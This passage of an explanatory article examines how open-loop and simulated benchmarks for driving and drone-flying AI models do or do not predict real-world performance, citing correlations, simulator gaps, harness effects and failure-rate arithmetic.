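| Simulator to real machine | Software imitates the camera, the tyres and the traffic | Lenses get dirty and tyres slip |
| Average case to rare case | The score averages over a fixed set of situations | One failure in a million trips can matter more than the average |
| Paused world to real time | Traffic may wait for the model's answer | Traffic keeps moving |
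| Test harness to deployed system | Researchers choose the prompts, tools and controls | The owner adds other sensors, controllers and staff |

### Errors that recordings hide

An open-loop test hides small errors that would build up on a road. In the earlier example of a car taking a 50 m bend at 10 m/s, a model that steers 2.5 degrees instead of 3 would put the car on a curve with a radius of 60 m. After a distance *d*, the car is about (*d*²/2) × (1/50 − 1/60) outside its intended path. That is 17 cm after one second, 67 cm after two and 1.5 m after three, when the car also points about 6 degrees away from the lane. Careful drivers rarely get into that position, so recordings contain few examples of how to recover from it.

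A driving system can get a good open-loop score without using any camera images or lidar. Many researchers had been testing systems on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, by measuring the L2 error, which is the distance between the path a system planned and the path the human driver took. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a simple network that received only the car's own motion, such as its speed and past path. Its average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of systems that used camera images or lidar, although those systems did better at avoiding collisions. The car's own motion can be enough to predict its path because, for example, a car doing 10 m/s on a straight road will usually be about 30 m further on after three seconds.

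Later in 2023, Li, Yu and colleagues found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that models with cameras also relied mainly on data about the car's own motion when given that data, because driving in nuScenes is relatively simple. A developer could therefore improve the score without improving the system's perception.

### How driving tests changed

Some researchers moved to closed-loop tests. *NuPlan* (2021) had already introduced one based on real driving data, and Bench2Drive followed in the CARLA simulator. Others kept the recordings but changed the scoring. NAVSIM, for example, checks a planned path of four seconds against rules:

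score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5 *TTC* + 5 *EP* + 2 *C*) / 12

*NC* measures whether a plan avoids causing a collision, and *DAC* measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A plan that clearly breaks either rule scores zero overall, whatever its other scores. The remaining terms measure safe time gap (*TTC*), progress (*EP*) and comfort (*C*).

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used published results to compare the older L2 error and the newer NAVSIM score with driving scores on Bench2Drive. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Less error should mean better driving, so a useful error measure should have a correlation close to −1. They report −0.36 for L2 error across seven systems, although the scores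 they list give only about −0.14. The correlation for the NAVSIM score was 0.90 across eight systems.

The newer open-loop test seems much better, but the samples are small. With eight systems, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as about 0.5, and seven systems are too few to show that L2 error is useless. Bench2Drive is also a simulator, so the correlation of 0.90 is between two tests and doesn't show how well either predicts driving on a road.

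SafeDrive ranked third of the eight systems on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, which prevents collisions but earns penalties for driving too slowly. Across the eight systems, progress was the best single predictor of the closed-loop score (0.83), and avoiding collisions was a much weaker one (0.45). Collisions still matter, but all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding them, which left little difference to measure.

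Open-loop scores are probably most reliable for comparing versions of one design, as Waymo's scaling study did. For comparisons between designs, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

### Fifteen models answer questions, then drive

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tests the step from recordings to driving with the same 15 vision-language models on both sides. Thirteen are general-purpose models and two had further training for driving. The benchmark has four levels, which its developers call ranks:

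1. **Perceptual grounding.** The model answers questions about one image, such as how far away the nearest vehicle is.
2. **Contextual memory.** Most questions require it to combine several cameras or moments, for example to count the different vehicles that appear over five seconds.
3. **Mental reasoning.** It predicts what a road user will do next, or puts images in the right order.
4. **Closed-loop execution.** It drives a simulated car through 100 scenarios of ten types, such as intersections, merging and roundabouts.

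The first three ranks are open-loop and contain 14,000 questions. In the fourth, the model receives a front-camera image, an overhead view of the route, the car's speed and the coordinates of the road ahead. It outputs a steering value and a target speed, which simple software turns into throttle and brake.

The closed-loop score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a safety factor and an efficiency factor, each between 0 and 1. A car that completes 60% of its route and then hits another vehicle, with a safety factor of 0.2 and an efficiency factor of 0.9, scores 10.8 out of 100. The best model averaged 12.6.

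| Model and size in billions of parameters | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 | 54.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 | 49.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 49.5 | 12.6 |
| InternVL3, 78 | 46.9 | 3.1 |
| InternVL3.5, 38 | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 | 46.3 | 0.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5, 9 | 45.5 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 | 45.1 | 0.9 |
| ZwZ, 8 | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 | 43.9 | 0.4 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 | 43.5 | 0.7 |
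| ReasonDrive, 7 (trained for driving) | 43.1 | 4.2 |
| Pixtral, 12 | 42.3 | 0.7 |
| InternVL3.5, 2 | 39.3 | 1.2 |
| DA-DriveLM, 4 (trained for driving) | 38.3 | 0.02 |

Models that answered questions better generally drove better. The rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.66 for perceptual grounding, 0.60 for contextual memory and 0.42 for mental reasoning. It was about 0.63 for the overall open-loop score, calculated from the figures in the table.

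The researchers do not seem to have chosen the weights in the overall score to make it predict driving. They gave perception and memory 30% each and reasoning 40%, then divided each share among the question types, giving less to those whose results overlapped with others. They used open-loop results for all of this, so the correlation with driving is not built into the score. However, the score gives the most weight to reasoning, which predicted driving least well. Reasoning may still matter more than its correlation of 0.42 suggests, because only two question types measured it.

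The size of an open-loop gain poorly predicted the size of the driving gain. From the 12-billion-parameter to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the open-loop score rose by about 3 points, while the driving score rose more than seventeenfold. From the smallest to the largest InternVL3.5 model, the open-loop score rose by 7 points, but the driving score stayed at about 1.

Driving scores also varied a lot between scenarios. Every model scored below 1 out of 100 in the turning scenarios, but Gemma 27B scored 44 when the car ahead braked suddenly. A model can respond to a braking car mainly by slowing down, whereas a turn takes a series of well-timed steering commands.

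Each model drove each scenario only once, so small differences in score mean little. Nine of the fifteen models had driving scores below 1.3, and their order could easily change in a second run.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-VL 8B on the types of question where it lagged furthest behind the best models. Its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0 without any closed-loop practice. This suggests, more strongly than a correlation could, that improving the skills the questions test can improve driving. However, two of the fifteen models still drove better, even though its open-loop score had risen to 66, well above any of theirs.

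Three narrower training sets, on perception, memory and prediction, raised the driving score to 4.9, 5.2 and 4.6. Such similar gains from training on different skills suggest that part of the improvement came from something the sets shared, such as practice with road images or with short answers in a fixed format. Training another copy of the model on unrelated questions would have tested this.

### Which general benchmarks tracked flying

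People who follow AI progress mostly see scores on general benchmarks, which don't involve vehicles. Park and colleagues compared nine general models' scores on several of these benchmarks with how well the models flew in their drone simulator. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Overall success | Coming within range | Declaring arrival once there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
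| SysBench | Following a system prompt through a conversation | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| IFEval | Following instructions in a single reply | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| MME | General understanding of images | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| MMStar | General understanding of images, with other questions | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

SysBench is relevant to declaring arrival because the rule for when to declare was in the system prompt, and the model had to apply it to a new image at every step. Finding the target and flying to it depend more on other abilities, which may be why SysBench's correlation with coming within range was only 0.62.

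The high correlations are less impressive than they look because the nine models range from 2 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems, and almost any test that ranks large models above small ones will roughly predict how they rank in flight. MMStar still predicted that ranking poorly, although it is meant to measure much the same thing as MME.

A buyer would more often choose between several strong models, and the benchmarks were less useful for that choice. Of the four large commercial models, GPT-5 had the lowest scores on SysBench, IFEval and MME, but it was the most successful with moving targets. It also responded fastest, and none of these benchmarks measures response speed.

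General benchmarks can also fail to predict how a specialised system will perform. The small Cosmos model that Park and colleagues trained for flying scored 6.5 out of 100 on SysBench, the lowest of any model, yet it succeeded in 96% of the runs in which it came within range. It had learned from examples when to declare arrival, so it didn't need to be good at following system prompts.

### Simulators that are too kind or too harsh

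An automated driving system can pass in simulation but fail on the road, or fail only in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case false confidence and the second a false alarm. It reviews 235 studies and lists six places where simulation and reality can differ: the road and weather, other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its own position, its steering and brakes, and the computer that runs the software.

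*Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a probable false alarm. A driving system failed every run in an ordinary simulator but completed every run when the researchers replaced the simulator's images with images reconstructed from the real location. The replacement also brought its path closer to the one it had driven on the real road. There were only three runs of each kind, but the result suggests that the artificial images caused the failures.

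A simulator can also overstate one risk while understating another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated car with a real one in a J-turn, in which the car reverses and then spins to face forwards. The simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was between 3.5 and 11 times the real car's, but its peak roll was only about a tenth as large. An engineer who trusted the simulator might worry too much about skidding and too little about tipping over.

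### A world that waits

Many simulators slow down or stop while a model computes its response, which removes the penalty for being slow. Park and colleagues tested this almost by accident when they ran a smaller set of flights in Isaac Sim, where one large scene needed about eleven seconds of computing for each simulated second. A target therefore moved for only about 0.4 simulated seconds during a four-second response.

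| Model | Delay per step | Success in the slowed simulator | Success in the main simulator | Success with a real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 75% | 64% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 71% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4 s | 46% | 21% | 10% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 0.6 s | 18% | 31% | 55% |

The slowed simulator did not predict which model would fly the real drone best. Qwen3.5-27B, the fastest model, responds within about a second and came last in that simulator but first with the real drone. Time isn't the only possible explanation for the change in rank, because the places, targets and images also differed. The model's score fell from 39% in the main simulator to 14% in the slowed one, mainly because it declared arrival too far from the target.

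### The same model in another harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which the model has to work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the information the model has in front of it.

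The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare Astra with other companies' models. A business using Astra would choose the best software available, so the higher figure might be a better guide to the performance it would get. Neither figure measures the model alone. Scores can also rise from one year to the next because the harness improved, so a rise shows that the model improved only if the harness stayed the same.

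When a model operates a machine, the harness also includes the controls. Wu and colleagues more than doubled Astra's successes with a real robot by changing their setup. A deployed machine differs even more from the test. Waymo's vision-language model is only one part of the taxi, so no score for the model alone could predict the taxi's crash rate.

### A thousand trips without a failure

Suppose a driving system completes 1,000 simulated trips without a failure. If its true failure rate is one trip in 10,000, the chance of this result is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the rate is one in ten million, the chance is 99.99%. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 52%, so the test provides almost no evidence about which is correct. Yet a fleet that gives half a million rides a week would have 50 failures a week at the first rate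 and one every 20 weeks at the second.

By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 simulated trips without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, and about 30 million to rule out a rate of one in ten million. This assumes that the simulated trips are a fair sample of real ones.

Testers can find rare failures in fewer trials by staging rare situations. Suppose a fleet meets a closed lane on one trip in 1,000 and mishandles one closure in ten, so it fails on one trip in 10,000. A tester who stages 30 closures has a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure. But this method finds only failures that occur in the kinds of situations testers thought to stage.

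*Fail2Drive* (2026) uses a version of this method in CARLA. It pairs a familiar route with a changed one in the same place with the same traffic, so any drop in performance must come from the change. This helps show whether a system has learned something general about driving or only the look of its training routes.

Longer routes also reveal weaknesses that don't show up on short ones. Ling and colleagues list success rates on Bench2Drive's short routes of 69% for HiP-AD and 67% for SimLingo. On the long routes of Longest6 v2, HiP-AD's driving score was 7 and SimLingo's was 22.

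### The case for benchmarks

Simulated tests let researchers repeat a dangerous situation as often as they like without putting anyone at risk. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports a survey in which about half of the follow-up responses included a warning that simulation may miss real conditions. Most practitioners still use it for closed-loop tests before road testing, because physical tests are expensive and complicated.

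Open-loop tests are simpler still. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls them inexpensive and reproducible, but unable to measure accumulating errors or recovery. But they don't always take less computing time. In *DriveHierarchy*, answering the questions took 48 to 144 hours of graphics-processor time per model, while the driving took 36 to 72.

Benchmarks also allow systems to be compared under the same conditions. Waymo's and Tesla's fleets drive on different roads under different rules, but two models in a simulator can face the same cyclist at the same moment.

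Models with higher benchmark scores often perform better in real use too. Across 20 combinations of model and task, Park and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.57 between simulated and real flights. That is good enough to decide which models to try first, though the model that did best in simulation did not do best in real flights. Scores are a less reliable guide to how well a model will perform in absolute terms, since METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones.

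A very low score is usually more informative than a high one. If a model can't get round a simulated corner, it shouldn't drive on a street unless the simulator caused the failure, but getting round every corner only justifies giving it a harder test.

### What a predictive test would have to measure

To predict how a machine will do at work, a test would have to estimate how often it fails per trip or per hour, in a stated operating domain. One way is to add up the contributions of different situations:

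failures per trip = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *u*

Here *f* is how often a trip includes a given situation, *p* is the chance that the machine mishandles it, and *u* covers everything nobody thought to test. The closed lanes above contribute 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one failure in 10,000 trips. If police officers direct traffic on one trip in 5,000 and the car mishandles a fifth of these encounters, they add one failure in 25,000 trips. Recordings of ordinary driving can supply *f* and staged tests can supply *p*, but only long experience in the field can put a limit on *u*.

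The staged tests would need to use the complete system, with its real sensors and computer, and keep the clock running while it decides. Some runs should start after a mistake, for example with the car halfway out of its lane, to measure recovery. Testers should also record how often a person helped, and whether the machine recognised that it had finished or needed to stop. They would have to repeat the tests after any major software update.

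To test a forecast of a machine's failure rate, its developers would have to publish the forecast before the machine goes into operation and compare it with the actual rate. Research so far rarely connects the parts of such a forecast. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: what the sensors detect, how the system drives, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes.

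To test whether general AI makes the difference, researchers would also have to compare an older and a newer general model in the same machine, with nothing else changed, and check whether the failure rate falls in actual use as well as in the forecast.
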